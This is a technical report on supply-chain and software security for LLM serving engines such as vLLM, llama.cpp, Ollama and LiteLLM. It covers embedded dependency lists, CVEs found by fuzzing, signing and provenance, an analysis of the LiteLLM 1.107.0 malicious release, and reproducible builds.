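Rust programs don't contain a list of their dependencies by default. cargo-auditable, an open-source addition to Cargo, writes a compressed list of packages and versions into the program, usually adding only a few kilobytes. Trivy and Grype can read this list. The publisher has to use the tool during the build, because an operator can't reconstruct a full list from the finished file. C code inside a Rust package may not be listed under its own name.

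C and C++ have no standard equivalent. Their developers use many different package systems or simply copy source code into their repositories, so the linker has no common list to record. A finished program may contain a build ID, which identifies the build but not its components. Auditors can search the file for text such as "OpenSSL 1.1.1w", but many libraries contain no version text. PyXSieve, which identifies libraries inside Python wheels, would probably do worse once a linker had merged the separate library files into one program.

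For a C++ engine such as llama.cpp, an operator must get an SBOM from the publisher or build the program from known source. The dependency lists that Go and Rust builds can embed are more convenient, but anyone who controls the build can falsify them.

### What a GPU server still has to load

A server that uses an NVIDIA GPU can't be fully static, because libcuda.so has to match the host's driver. A developer can statically link other parts, including the CUDA runtime and cuBLAS on Linux, but the runtime still opens libcuda.so when the program starts using the GPU. The program's hash doesn't cover libcuda.so, and an attacker who controls where the program looks for it can still substitute a fake copy.

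With cuBLAS linked into the program, the operator also can't swap the library file in an emergency and has to wait for the engine's publisher to build a new release.

A server that runs models on the CPU can in principle be fully statically linked. Even then, glibc, the usual C library on Linux, may load shared libraries to look up network addresses. Developers who want to avoid this often use another C library, such as musl.

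Neither llama.cpp nor Ollama normally comes as one self-contained file. A standard Linux build of llama.cpp produces a server program and several shared libraries, including one for each type of hardware. Developers can use a build option to put the project's own libraries inside the program instead. Another option does the same for the CUDA libraries where NVIDIA offers static versions. Some ready-made builds instead include several CPU libraries, and the server loads the best one when it starts.

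Ollama's Linux download has a main program written mostly in Go and a folder of shared libraries. The folder includes code for different CPUs and GPUs and copies of NVIDIA's cuBLAS. The download has far fewer pieces than a Python image, but the operator still has to protect the whole folder.

The command `readelf -d` lists the shared libraries named in a program file. It misses any that the program loads while running, such as llama.cpp's hardware libraries in some builds. On Linux, `/proc/<pid>/maps` gives a more complete list because it shows the files a running process has loaded.

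### How much Python have vLLM and LiteLLM removed?

vLLM's developers added an experimental Rust frontend in version 0.22.0. It receives requests, converts text to tokens and formats the answers. Inferact's *vllm-frontend-rs*, the description of the original project, explains that this program passes the work to vLLM's existing Python engine. In the usual arrangement, Python also starts the Rust program. The same division applies on Apple hardware, where vLLM's *Rust Frontend (experimental)* has the engine running in a Python subprocess.

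The Rust frontend is off by default, and its executable, vllm-rs, is inside the vLLM Python package, so turning it on removes no packages from the server. The vLLM dependency list from just before the change includes FastAPI and other web packages, which the default Python frontend still needs. For now, vLLM's developers maintain a Rust dependency tree as well as the Python one.

Operators can gain some security by running the two parts separately. Inferact documents a mode in which vllm-rs runs without a local engine and connects to Python engines elsewhere. An operator could put vllm-rs in a small container without Python and allow outside requests only to that container. An intruder in that container could read prompts but would not automatically have access to the weights. The intruder could still send messages to the engine, so the operator would have to restrict and monitor that connection.

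The name vllm-rs is easy to confuse with *vLLM.rs*, a separate engine that its PyPI page describes as written in Rust without PyTorch. That engine comes closer to a server without Python, although its CUDA version still needs NVIDIA's driver. NVIDIA also has a Rust backend for running vLLM under Dynamo, its system for serving models across several machines, but it calls the backend a development preview and recommends the Python backend for production.

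In June, LiteLLM (2026) announced a gateway that would run every step of handling a request in Rust, with a target date of December 1. The main reasons were speed and memory. In the company's test, the Rust gateway handled 6,782 requests a second and used 32 MB of memory, while the Python version handled 453 and used 359 MB. Customers' Python plugins would continue to run in a separate process. Removing Python completely would break those plugins, so LiteLLM put that off.

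The company later narrowed the December target to the most common requests on one route, /v1/messages. LiteLLM's post *Routing in Rust* reports that version 1.110.0 moved all decisions about where to send requests and when to retry them to Rust, and deleted more than 50,000 lines of Python. But according to LiteLLM's *Rust AI Gateway*, in late November the Python server ran text recognition and one provider's audio transcription in Rust, and still ran all other routes in Python. LiteLLM had not published a ready-made image of the standalone Rust server.

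The deleted lines were LiteLLM's own code, so removing them does not by itself shorten the dependency tree. Because LiteLLM ships the Rust code inside its Python wheel, someone with a stolen PyPI token could still add a startup file to a release, as the attackers did in March. Auditing may also become harder for a while as compiled Rust replaces readable Python.

### Flaws in the server's own code

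Software with few dependencies, such as llama.cpp, can still have security flaws. Its developers write their own code for reading model files and handling requests, mostly in languages that do not prevent memory errors. CVE-2026-21869 describes one such error in the llama.cpp server. A user could send a negative value for the number of old tokens to discard when the model's context was full, which would make the server write outside its allotted memory. This could crash the server or possibly let the attacker run code.

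The code that reads GGUF, llama.cpp's model file format, has also had flaws. The project's developers fixed an integer overflow there in 2025 (CVE-2025-53630), but the fix missed some cases, which led to CVE-2026-27940. Static linking protects against neither flaw, since the faulty code is in llama.cpp itself.

Go prevents many memory errors, but not mistakes in a program's logic. In Ollama 0.6.7, a malicious model server could make the program send a login token to the attacker (CVE-2025-51471).

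vLLM's own code has similar problems. The release notes for *v0.29.0* include a limit on one text field because very long values could exhaust the scheduler's CPU time. They also describe removing keys from startup logs, including the log of the Rust frontend. The vLLM manual warns that the server's API key protects only routes beginning with /v1, /v2 or /inference. Another route, /invocations, also runs the model but requires no key. LiteLLM's *June Townhall Updates* counts 24 vulnerabilities patched in four weeks, without separating the gateway's own flaws from those in its dependencies.

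The clearest evidence on serving engines comes from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*. A fuzzer is a program that sends software many altered inputs and watches for failures. Most fuzzers change one input at a time, but serving engines process many users' requests together. The researchers' tool, GRIEF, therefore changes whole sequences of requests:

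1. It starts with a list of requests, their prompts and the time at which to send each one.
2. It shifts the times, adds or cancels requests, and combines parts of different lists.
3. It runs each new list on a live server and watches for delays, crashes, wrong answers and unusual use of the KV cache, where the engine keeps intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them.
4. It replays suspicious lists to see whether the failure happens again.

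Changed answers are hard to judge because small rounding differences can make a model choose another token. GRIEF finds the first token that differs between the original run and the replay, then compares the two tokens' probabilities in the replay. If these are 0.41 and 0.40, their natural logarithms differ by about 0.02, and GRIEF can treat the change as a near tie. If they are 0.90 and 0.001, the difference is 6.8, which suggests that something in the server disturbed the original answer.

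The researchers assumed an attacker with ordinary access who sends only valid requests. They ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a small model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed ten and two received CVE numbers. Their breakdown by type adds up to 13:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| one request corrupts another's state or output | 5 | 2 | 7 |
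| one request severely slows others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| the server crashes or stops responding | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One of the confirmed flaws, CVE-2026-7141, let one user's request change another user's answer through the KV cache. Zhao and colleagues tested it with school mathematics problems on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They ran each problem alone, alongside a normal request and alongside an attacking request, ten times each. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, 48 at a party and 15 from her mother. The model correctly answered 87 when run alone. In all ten runs with the attacking request, it left out the first 24 and answered 63, in the same confident style.

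Three unrelated attack prompts produced exactly the same corrupted text, so the attacker could not choose what the wrong answer said. This differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in its input. The flaw is still serious because the user would see no obvious error, and the server's logs would not show one either.

A second test measured delays in vLLM. Eight clients sent normal requests, with a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. An attacker then sent the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, and their median wait was 18.8 seconds. The server did not crash or report an error, and normal speed returned when the attack stopped. The attacker's request had added CPU work to the central loop that serves all clients, and the operating system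 repeatedly paused that loop.

GRIEF also crashed SGLang after about two minutes of testing. The crash involved LoRA adapters, small additions that adapt a model to a particular use. SGLang accepted each request on its own, but a certain mix of adapters, prompt lengths and arrival times left its scheduler with a wrong record of which adapters it had loaded. Replaying the recorded sequence of requests crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The last log entries before the crash looked mostly normal, so the cause would be hard to find without the recording.

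These failures come from how the engines share work and memory between requests, so using fewer packages would not remove them. Rewriting the engines in Rust would not necessarily help either, because a program can give one user's cached data to another without making a memory error that Rust would catch.

The researchers tested vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and SGLang 0.5.10.post1, which newer releases have since replaced. They did not test llama.cpp or Ollama, so the study can't show whether those engines have fewer flaws of this kind. llama.cpp's server also processes several requests together and reuses cached prompts, so it could have similar mistakes. Operators who need to keep customers from affecting one another can run a separate engine for each customer, though this uses more GPU memory.

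## What do signatures and build records prove about a release?

An operator who installs a prebuilt static program, Python wheel or container image depends on whoever built it. Signatures and build records provide some evidence of where the file came from. On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's own release system built and signed malware, so these checks did not alert users.

### From signatures to build records

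A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private one that the publisher keeps secret and a public one that the publisher gives out. To sign an image, a program calculates the image's digest and uses the private key to produce a signature for it. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest. Changing a single byte of the image changes the digest, so the check fails. But someone who steals the private key can make signatures that pass.

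Keyless signing avoids storing a private key at all. The best-known system for it is Sigstore, an open-source project whose signing tool is called cosign. On GitHub, where a file of build instructions is called a workflow, it works roughly like this:

1. The build job asks GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which workflow is running, in which repository and on which branch.
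2. Cosign creates a new pair of keys and sends Sigstore the public key and the identity token.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. Cosign signs the image's digest and enters the signature in Rekor, a public log designed so that nobody can quietly change or remove an entry.
5. Cosign discards the private key.

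The log entry shows that the signing took place before the certificate expired, so users can still check the signature years later. Publishers can also watch the log for signatures they did not expect.

PyPI's Trusted Publishing uses the same kind of identity token for uploads. A project's maintainers register the repository and workflow that may publish its releases. When that workflow runs, PyPI exchanges the identity token for an upload token that expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived token for an attacker to steal. Trusted Publishing controls who can upload a file, but it doesn't by itself give users anything to check after downloading it.

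A provenance attestation is a signed record that links a file's hash to the build that produced it. It can include the build service, the workflow and the source repository. PyPI accepts attestations from projects that use Trusted Publishing and publishes them alongside the files.

SLSA, the framework of security requirements, sorts builds into levels according to how hard their provenance is to forge:

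| Build level | What the publisher needs | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a provenance record, which may be unsigned | mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | a hosted build service that creates and signs the record | changes to the file or record after the build |
| 3 | a service that also isolates builds and keeps its signing keys away from the build steps | a build that interferes with another or forges its own record |

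SLSA has separate levels for source code, and the highest requires two people to review each change. A project can meet all of these requirements and still release harmful code.

### What a user has to check

Anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid Sigstore signature for their own workflow, so an operator has to check who signed an image as well as whether the signature is valid. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* lists the expected signer as the release.yml workflow on the main branch of the project-releaser repository, under the company's GitHub account, BerriAI.

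The guide warns against accepting a looser pattern. If an operator accepts any workflow under the BerriAI account, an attacker who can add a branch to any repository there could run a workflow on it and produce an acceptable signature. Requiring the exact identity would exclude that signature because the identity specifies the repository, workflow file and branch.

The check also has to happen before the software runs, but Docker and Kubernetes don't verify cosign signatures by default. Operators can add the Sigstore Policy Controller to Kubernetes, which blocks containers whose images fail the check. AWS has no built-in check of these signatures at deployment, so LiteLLM recommends running cosign in the deployment pipeline there. Google's Binary Authorization can check signatures made with a stored key but not keyless ones, so publishers who switch to keyless signing can make automatic checks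 harder for some of their users.

Operators of the Policy Controller can list several acceptable signers, and an image passes if any one of them signed it. An old key left on the list therefore weakens the policy. Operators should also deploy the exact digest they checked, because someone could move a tag between the check and the deployment.

An ordinary pip installation doesn't require attestations, and requiring them would be impractical while many Python packages have none. An operator who wants to verify attestations has to run a separate check and keep a list of the expected repository for each package. For vLLM 0.21.0, that list would need 69 entries for the direct dependencies alone.

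There seems to be no public count of how many serving packages publish attestations or how many of their users verify them. The two main Python engines are a poor sign for adoption, since neither vLLM 0.29.0 nor SGLang 1.0.0 was uploaded to PyPI through Trusted Publishing. Users therefore probably have no PyPI attestation to check for either release.

### How LiteLLM came to sign malware

On May 27, 2026, someone committed a configuration file to one of LiteLLM's public repositories. It contained the master key to the company's copy of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. Wang reports that the team quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit and noted that the key needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked it. Overwriting a commit does not make a leaked key safe, because someone may already have copied it and GitHub can keep the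 old commit available to anyone who knows its hash.

The agents needed a GitHub login to propose changes. LiteLLM had given the platform a token from the account of its GitHub organisation's owner instead of creating an account with limited rights. On October 10, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied this token, which gave them control of all the company's repositories. Two-factor login didn't stop them because GitHub issues this kind of token after the second factor and doesn't require that factor again, even before sensitive changes.

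The attacker then added branches to internal repositories with workflows that collected any secrets available to the build system. These workflows gave the attacker two engineers' GitHub tokens and access to several other internal systems, where the attacker mainly looked for keys to AI model providers. The security company Socket independently found traces of this activity. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, dates the workflows to 11 days before the malicious release, which matches Wang's account.

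LiteLLM kept its release workflow in project-releaser, separate from the main source code. The attacker tried to make the workflow fetch the code from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked this, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable the rules and push the change. The attacker started the release with one engineer's stolen token and could approve it with the other's, because that week LiteLLM had relaxed its rule requiring approval from a device in its office.

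The pipeline then built the attacker's code, signed the images and published version 1.107.0. LiteLLM's public source code never contained the malware.

The company's early explanations were partly wrong. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary based on them, reports that the attacker probably took a GitHub token from the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server. Wang's later account gives the leaked master key as the explanation instead. The initial report also emphasised that the attacker had to defeat ["multiple independent security controls"]. They were less independent than that, because the owner's token could override the repository's rules and also led to the two engineers' tokens.

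### What the release did and who received it

The attacker added three files to all seven wheels of LiteLLM 1.107.0. As in the March release 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever Python started. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two parts of the malware. One collected SSH keys, cloud logins, browser passwords, tokens for AI tools and the provider keys in a LiteLLM gateway's database. The other was a backdoor that looked up a server address in a file on GitHub every hour, then downloaded and ran code from that server.

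The malware sent the stolen data to litellm.dev, an address easily mistaken for LiteLLM's own, litellm.ai. Someone had registered litellm.dev on October 13. The malware encrypted the data before sending it, so even victims who had recorded all their network traffic could not tell which secrets the attacker got. LiteLLM told victims to replace every password and key that the infected machine could reach. Victims also had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling the package, because pip is a Python program and running it would have started the malware again.

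Park gives the exposure times for each place where LiteLLM publishes:

| Where | What was malicious | Time on October 21 (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | all seven wheels of version 1.107.0 | 11:39–13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Docker Hub | tags v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable | 11:46–14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | the same four tags on three images: litellm, litellm-database and litellm-non_root | 11:46–13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |

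Park credits the security company Upwind with the first report. LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00 UTC, just before 6 a.m. in California. The images stayed up longer than the wheels because, according to Wang, the team had to wake the people who had access to the Docker registry. Customers using LiteLLM's separate enterprise registry were not affected.

Wiz put downloads from PyPI at about 49,000. Martin writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but the download figure does not establish that. As in March, repeated downloads by mirrors and automated build systems inflate the count, so the number of infected machines could be well below 49,000. But one copy in a company's mirror can reach many machines, and the PyPI figure leaves out people who downloaded the container images. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the number of infected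 machines.

No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26, but there were victims, since the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins that same day.

### Why the defences added after March failed

In March the attackers used stolen publishing credentials to upload malware without going through LiteLLM's release process. The company then rebuilt that process around isolated environments and fewer stored secrets. In its announcement, LiteLLM said it hoped users could be confident that its releases were "safe and from us", and that it planned to publish SLSA provenance so users could verify where a release came from.

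| Defence | Effect on an attack like March's | Effect in October |
|---|---|---|
| separate release repository | keeps publishing rights away from a compromised scanner | delayed the attacker, who then overrode its rules |
| Trusted Publishing | leaves no long-lived PyPI token to steal | none, because the upload came from LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| fixed version tags on Docker Hub | none, because the March attackers published no images | protected older versions, but not the new version or moving tags such as "latest" |
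| signed images | none, because the malware was in Python packages | none, because the pipeline signed the malicious images |

Trusted Publishing would have stopped the March attackers from uploading with a stolen token, but only if the compromised scanner ran outside the publishing job. Malicious code inside that job could have requested an upload token. A separate release repository helps keep scanners and other tools out of the publishing job, so the two defences work best together.

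Image signing would have helped against an attacker who stole a registry password and pushed an image from somewhere else, because a server that enforced signature checks would have rejected an image without a valid signature. The October attacker's image had a valid signature, so an operator who verified it at noon that day would have got the same result as for a genuine release. Verification checks who signed the image and whether its content matches what was signed, and the malicious image passed both checks.

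Provenance would have had the same limit, because a level 3 build service could have accurately recorded that LiteLLM's release workflow built the image on GitHub. Mandatory review by two people might not have helped either, since the attacker held tokens from the owner and two engineers.

### Would a rule about the source repository have caught it?

The attacker made LiteLLM's workflow fetch code from the wrong repository. One remedy is to accept only releases built from BerriAI/litellm, the public source repository, but whether this works depends on which repository is listed in the signed record.

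LiteLLM's keyless certificates identify project-releaser, the repository where the workflow runs, regardless of where the workflow fetches its code. An operator who followed the guide's recommendation to require project-releaser in the certificate would have accepted October's malware. Requiring BerriAI/litellm instead would reject every genuine release.

A provenance attestation could also list the repository that supplied the code. If the workflow writes that entry, an attacker who can edit the workflow can enter the usual repository's name. The entry is much more useful if the build service records the download independently. A rule based on such a record would have blocked version 1.107.0. But SLSA does not require a complete list of these inputs even at level 3, so an operator can't assume the entry will be there.

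A stricter source rule would have caught the actual attack, but probably not a determined attacker who knew about the rule. With the owner's token, the attacker could have put the malware in BerriAI/litellm and built the release from there, which would have satisfied the rule. However, the malicious files would then have been in a busy public repository, where someone might have spotted them sooner.

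Operators could instead accept only reviewed versions of the release workflow. Sigstore certificates for GitHub builds include the commit from which the workflow ran. The October attacker had to push a new commit to redirect the build, so operators could have rejected the release if this check had been available. LiteLLM signed with a stored key at the time, and the check has been possible only since November. It requires someone to review each legitimate change to the workflow, and the list of accepted commits must be stored where an attacker with access to LiteLLM's GitHub account can't reach it.

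Another option is to compare the published files with the public source. SafeDep, the company where Singh works, compared every file in the release's source archive with LiteLLM's public history. The official tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to a commit from 06:59 UTC, but the archive matched a commit from 08:50, apart from five edited files. Four of the edits also appear in genuine releases. The fifth added a one-line instruction for the build tool to include a folder called "cook". The source archive didn't contain that folder, so the added line was the only visible sign of the malware in the archive.

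An automatic check for an exact match would have flagged this release, but also genuine releases with the four routine edits, so users might soon have learned to ignore it. A narrower check on the wheels looks more practical. Each wheel contains a list of its files, and in version 1.107.0 that list included the new startup file. An operator could hold back any release that adds a startup file until somebody has examined it, which would have caught both this release and LiteLLM 1.82.8. Rebuilding the wheels from the public source could reveal subtler changes if the builds are reproducible.

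### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

To end the attacker's existing access, LiteLLM locked its public registries, removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers. Revoking the tokens also fixed the original mistake with the master key, but it doesn't ensure that someone will revoke the next leaked key.

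On October 23 the company replaced its image-signing key, in case the attacker had copied the old one. Any malicious image still held in a private mirror will pass a signature check against the old public key. LiteLLM therefore tells users to trust that key only for images published before version 1.107.0.

When a project replaces a key, users also need a way to check that the new one is genuine. LiteLLM published its new key through GitHub, where the attacker had just had full control. A week later, LiteLLM noted that GitHub now showed the commit with the new key as verified, and added the key's fingerprint to the incident report on its own website, so users could compare it with the key on GitHub.

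Since version 1.111.0-dev.3, published on November 15, LiteLLM has used keyless signing for all new releases, including updates to older versions. This removes the risk of a stolen signing key and creates a public log of every signature. Keyless signing alone would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker ran the genuine workflow and would have received a certificate with the expected identity.

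Keyless signing also makes it harder to withdraw trust after a compromise. A publisher who signs with a stored key can replace it and tell users to stop trusting the old one, but a workflow's identity stays the same after an attack. If attackers misuse LiteLLM's workflow again, users will have to block the bad images by digest, or LiteLLM will have to move its releases to a workflow with a different name.

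Some of the other changes limit how far a bad release can spread. LiteLLM no longer updates the main-latest tag and discourages using main-stable, two of the tags that delivered malware in October. But main-stable and "latest" still move with new releases, so operators who use either remain exposed.

LiteLLM also reports that the security company Trail of Bits has finished reviewing its code, with fixes to follow over three to four weeks. The fixes should remove flaws from the gateway, but the October attacker did not need a flaw in the gateway. The private registry for early security fixes, which LiteLLM announced six days after the attack, does not address the October failure either.

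The October failure happened mostly because one GitHub account had broad permissions. If the agent platform had used an account that could only propose changes, the leaked master key would not have led to control of the release repository. Restoring the requirement for approval from the office device would protect against the theft of an engineer's token. The final approval would have to come from a system that nobody can change through GitHub to protect against the theft of an owner's token as well.

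## Can outsiders rebuild a serving stack and get the same files?

LiteLLM's October release passed its signature check because the attacker controlled the system that built and signed it. An outsider can build the same version on another machine and compare the two copies. If the build is reproducible, they should match bit for bit, so any code added during the original build shows up as a difference.

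Outsiders can already rebuild most of Debian and get the same files, but they can do this for only a small share of the packages on PyPI. Nobody seems to have published a matching rebuild of the GPU software in a serving stack.

### How rebuilders compare files

Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, describes a service that rebuilds the packages Debian distributes:

1. When Debian builds a package, its build machine saves a .buildinfo file with the exact versions of the compiler and the other packages present.
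2. The rebuilder reads this file and fetches those versions from an archive of old packages.
3. It sets up a clean system with them and builds the package from Debian's source code.
4. It compares the result with the package on Debian's download server and publishes the outcome.

Debian users can run a small program to see how many of their installed packages have passed. On Levsen's example system, 60 of 2,268 had not.

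A match shows that the published package corresponds to that source code, built with those tools. An attacker who altered the package on Debian's build machine would also have to alter the rebuilder's copy in the same way. With a single rebuilder, operators still have to trust whoever runs it, so Levsen asks other people to set up their own. An operator could then require matching results from, say, three rebuilders under separate control. Levsen lists a system for sharing and comparing such results through public logs as future work.

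A match doesn't show that the source code is safe. Every faithful rebuild of vLLM 0.14.0 would contain the code behind February's video flaw.

A lock file fixes which files an operator installs, while a rebuild checks how one of those files was built. Rebuilders still need something like a lock file, because they can't recreate a build without knowing which tool versions it used.

Identical software also doesn't guarantee identical answers from a model. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times, with random word choice turned off, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server grouped requests into batches of different sizes, and its GPU routines split long sums differently depending on the batch size. After the researchers switched to routines that always split the sums the same way, all 1,000 answers matched. But matching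 answers don't prove that the software is unmodified, which matters more for security, because a compromised server can give the expected answer to every test prompt while stealing credentials.

### Why two builds differ

Most differences between builds are harmless, but a rebuilder has to remove or explain them before a suspicious one stands out.

| Cause | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| timestamps | a tool writes the current time into a program or archive | set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that gives build tools a fixed date |
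| file order | two machines list the same folder in a different order | sort the files before linking or archiving them |
| build paths | the compiler stores the name of the folder where it worked | build in the same folder, or tell the compiler to replace the name |
| parallel compilation | tasks finish in a different order, and a tool writes results as they arrive | sort the results, or run that step as a single task |
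| downloads during the build | the build fetches a newer version the next day | download everything beforehand, check the hashes, then build offline |
| GPU compiler output | NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, puts random names and temporary file names into its output | use the same nvcc version, a fixed random seed and fixed file locations |

Levsen's list of common causes of differing builds repeats "timestamps" six times, followed by build paths and then everything else. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) cites research that found timestamps are also the main cause on PyPI. A wheel is a ZIP archive, which stores a date for each file, so two wheels with identical contents can have different hashes.

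A small difference in one file can also change another. A wheel contains a file called WHEEL that names the tool that built the wheel, such as "setuptools (75.6.0)". Someone who rebuilds the wheel with a newer setuptools gets a different WHEEL file, and so a different RECORD file, which lists the hash of every other file in the package.

The cause of a mismatch can be removed from the files before anyone compares them. Debian (2026) describes packages that differ only in their build ID, an identifier stored in a compiled program. The cause was probably a difference in debugging information, which Debian moves into a separate package that the automatic comparison doesn't cover.

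### Debian, NixOS and PyPI

The Reproducible Builds project (2026) runs an older Debian test alongside Levsen's service. The older test deliberately varies build conditions, such as the date or language setting, to find hidden causes of differences between builds. Levsen's service instead copies the original conditions as closely as possible.

| Debian packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs | Test | Share reproduced |
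|---|---|---|
| forky, the next release | original conditions, May 2026 | 97.2% |
| trixie, the current stable release | original conditions, May 2026 | 95.6% |
| security updates for trixie | original conditions, May 2026 | 82.7% |
| forky | varied conditions, June 2026 | 95.4% |

The last figure comes from the Reproducible Builds status page, where another 0.9% of packages failed to build at all. The low rate for security updates comes from a small sample, with only 15 failing source packages. It still matters because operators tend to install these updates quickly and with the least checking.

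Debian's software now blocks new packages from the testing distribution if they can't be reproduced. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions.

NixOS is a Linux distribution whose build recipes fix every input by hash. The best measurements of its reproducibility are older than Debian's. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from snapshots taken between 2017 and 2023. The share of Python packages that were reproducible rose from 27.64% in December 2017 to 98.28% in April 2023, while the share for Haskell stayed around 60%. Fixing the inputs is therefore not enough to make a build reproducible, because the language's own tools must also behave the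 same way each time. In 2026 Malka presented Lila, a system that lets many people monitor NixOS builds together.

PyPI lags far behind. Dietrich and White took up to five recent releases of each of about 2,400 popular packages, excluded those with compiled code, and tried to rebuild the remaining 10,449 releases with two tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild.

| Result, as a share of all 10,449 releases | macaron | OSS Rebuild |
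|---|---|---|
| the tool produced a wheel | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| the wheel matched PyPI's bit for bit | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| the wheel matched after removal of harmless differences | 34.3% | 41.9% |

Many rebuilds failed before any code ran. In 42% of its failures, macaron couldn't find the source repository. OSS Rebuild rejected 343 releases only because the package's name was written differently inside the wheel, such as "pygments" instead of "Pygments". Both tools also failed on LiteLLM. OSS Rebuild didn't support the build tool that version 1.83.13 used, and macaron couldn't obtain the exact build tool version that a pre-release of 1.84.0 required.

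A rebuild may finish but use the wrong source. To rebuild version 1.5.2 of the package freezegun, the tool macaron took the source commit from a signed build record. The record pointed to the commit that had triggered the release, but the developers' workflow had raised the version number in the following commit, so macaron built version 1.5.1. Oracle has since fixed this in macaron.

Blocking every wheel that doesn't match exactly would block almost all of them. The last row of the table comes from Dietrich and White's own tool, daleq4py, which ignores differences in the name of a recognised build tool, the layout of licence files, and comments and formatting in Python code. It still counts a changed line of working code as a difference. Dietrich and White reviewed the tool's rules by hand but didn't prove them correct, so an attacker might find a harmful change that the rules treat as harmless.

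OSS Rebuild takes a similar approach. The system works out a likely build recipe, runs it and removes known sources of variation before comparing the files, according to Google's description, quoted in Willison's *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (2025). If the files match, Google publishes a provenance attestation. Google can do this for old releases whose developers never published one, so operators don't have to wait for every project to change its release process. According to Google's project page, *OSS Rebuild*, the system covers only the most popular packages on PyPI, npm and the Rust index Crates.io.

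### How far can outsiders rebuild vLLM?

Anyone can compile PyTorch and vLLM from source, but producing the same wheels that the projects publish is much harder. The results above don't cover these wheels, because neither macaron nor OSS Rebuild builds packages with compiled parts. Dietrich and White excluded 1,731 releases, 14% of their sample, for this reason. Rebuilds would be most useful for these packages, since a reviewer can't read a compiled library the way they can read a Python file.

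| Part of the stack | What an outsider can do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary Python packages | rebuild most of them and match some | missing details about the source and build tools |
| PyTorch and vLLM wheels | compile similar wheels | no complete record of the build environment, and variable compiler output |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | check that everyone received the same file | NVIDIA doesn't publish the source |
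| GPU code that vLLM compiles at startup | repeat the compilation on the same type of GPU | no published file to compare it with |
| vLLM's container image | build a similar image | system packages that change from day to day |

A PyTorch wheel has no equivalent of Debian's .buildinfo file, so a rebuilder has to work out the compiler versions, settings and target GPU generations from the project's build scripts. The rebuilder also needs the original build container, because auditwheel copies some of its libraries into the wheel.

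nvcc is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Its manual documents one option that replaces the random numbers in generated names with a fixed seed, and another that keeps temporary file names the same from one build to the next. A project has to turn these options on in its official build, though. An outsider who uses them alone will get the same file every time, but not the file that the project published.

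The high rates for Linux distributions don't fill this gap. Levsen's service covers Debian's main section and its firmware, but Debian keeps the CUDA toolkit in a separate section for proprietary software. NixOS has recipes for PyTorch and vLLM, but they download NVIDIA's libraries as compiled files, and the official NixOS build service normally skips software with proprietary licences. The 98.28% figure for Python packages therefore probably includes no CUDA builds.

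AMD's libraries are open, so missing source code isn't a problem, but anyone rebuilding them would still have to deal with compiler output and missing build records. llama.cpp running on a CPU is probably the easiest engine to reproduce, since it needs few outside libraries and no GPU compiler.

Operators can already check their own part of the build by fixing every input by hash, building the serving image on two separately administered build services and comparing the results. To get matching images, they have to install system packages from a dated snapshot and set one timestamp for all the files. A mismatch could then reveal an intruder on one of the build services. Both images would still contain the same PyTorch wheel, so the comparison can't detect tampering at PyTorch.

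### Would a rebuild have exposed LiteLLM 1.107.0?

No public commit contained the three malicious files, so a wheel built from LiteLLM's public source would have lacked them. An exact comparison with the release would have shown a mismatch, but a clean release would probably have shown one too.

Singh found that the commit tagged as version 1.107.0 had its version number set to 1.108.0. A rebuilder who trusted the tag would have produced a wheel with the wrong number, much as macaron did with freezegun. By October LiteLLM's wheels also included compiled Rust code, so neither of the tools that Dietrich and White tested would have tried to build them.

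Comparing file lists would have worked much better, because no rebuild could have produced the three added files. None of the harmless differences in the table of causes adds a program that runs whenever Python starts.

The rebuilder would also have had to choose the source repository independently. When a release has a provenance attestation, Macaron uses it to find the source. If LiteLLM's pipeline had published an attestation pointing to the attacker's repository, a rebuilder who followed it could have built the malware and reported a match. Rebuilders can avoid this by keeping their own list of the projects' genuine repositories.

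Rebuilds also need to be fast to protect users. PyPI froze the release after 1 hour and 43 minutes, so a rebuild that finished that evening would have helped investigators but come too late to protect anyone. Operators who already wait a few days before installing new releases could use that time to look for a matching rebuild. Most packages won't have one, so operators would need a second rule for those, such as reviewing any newly added files.

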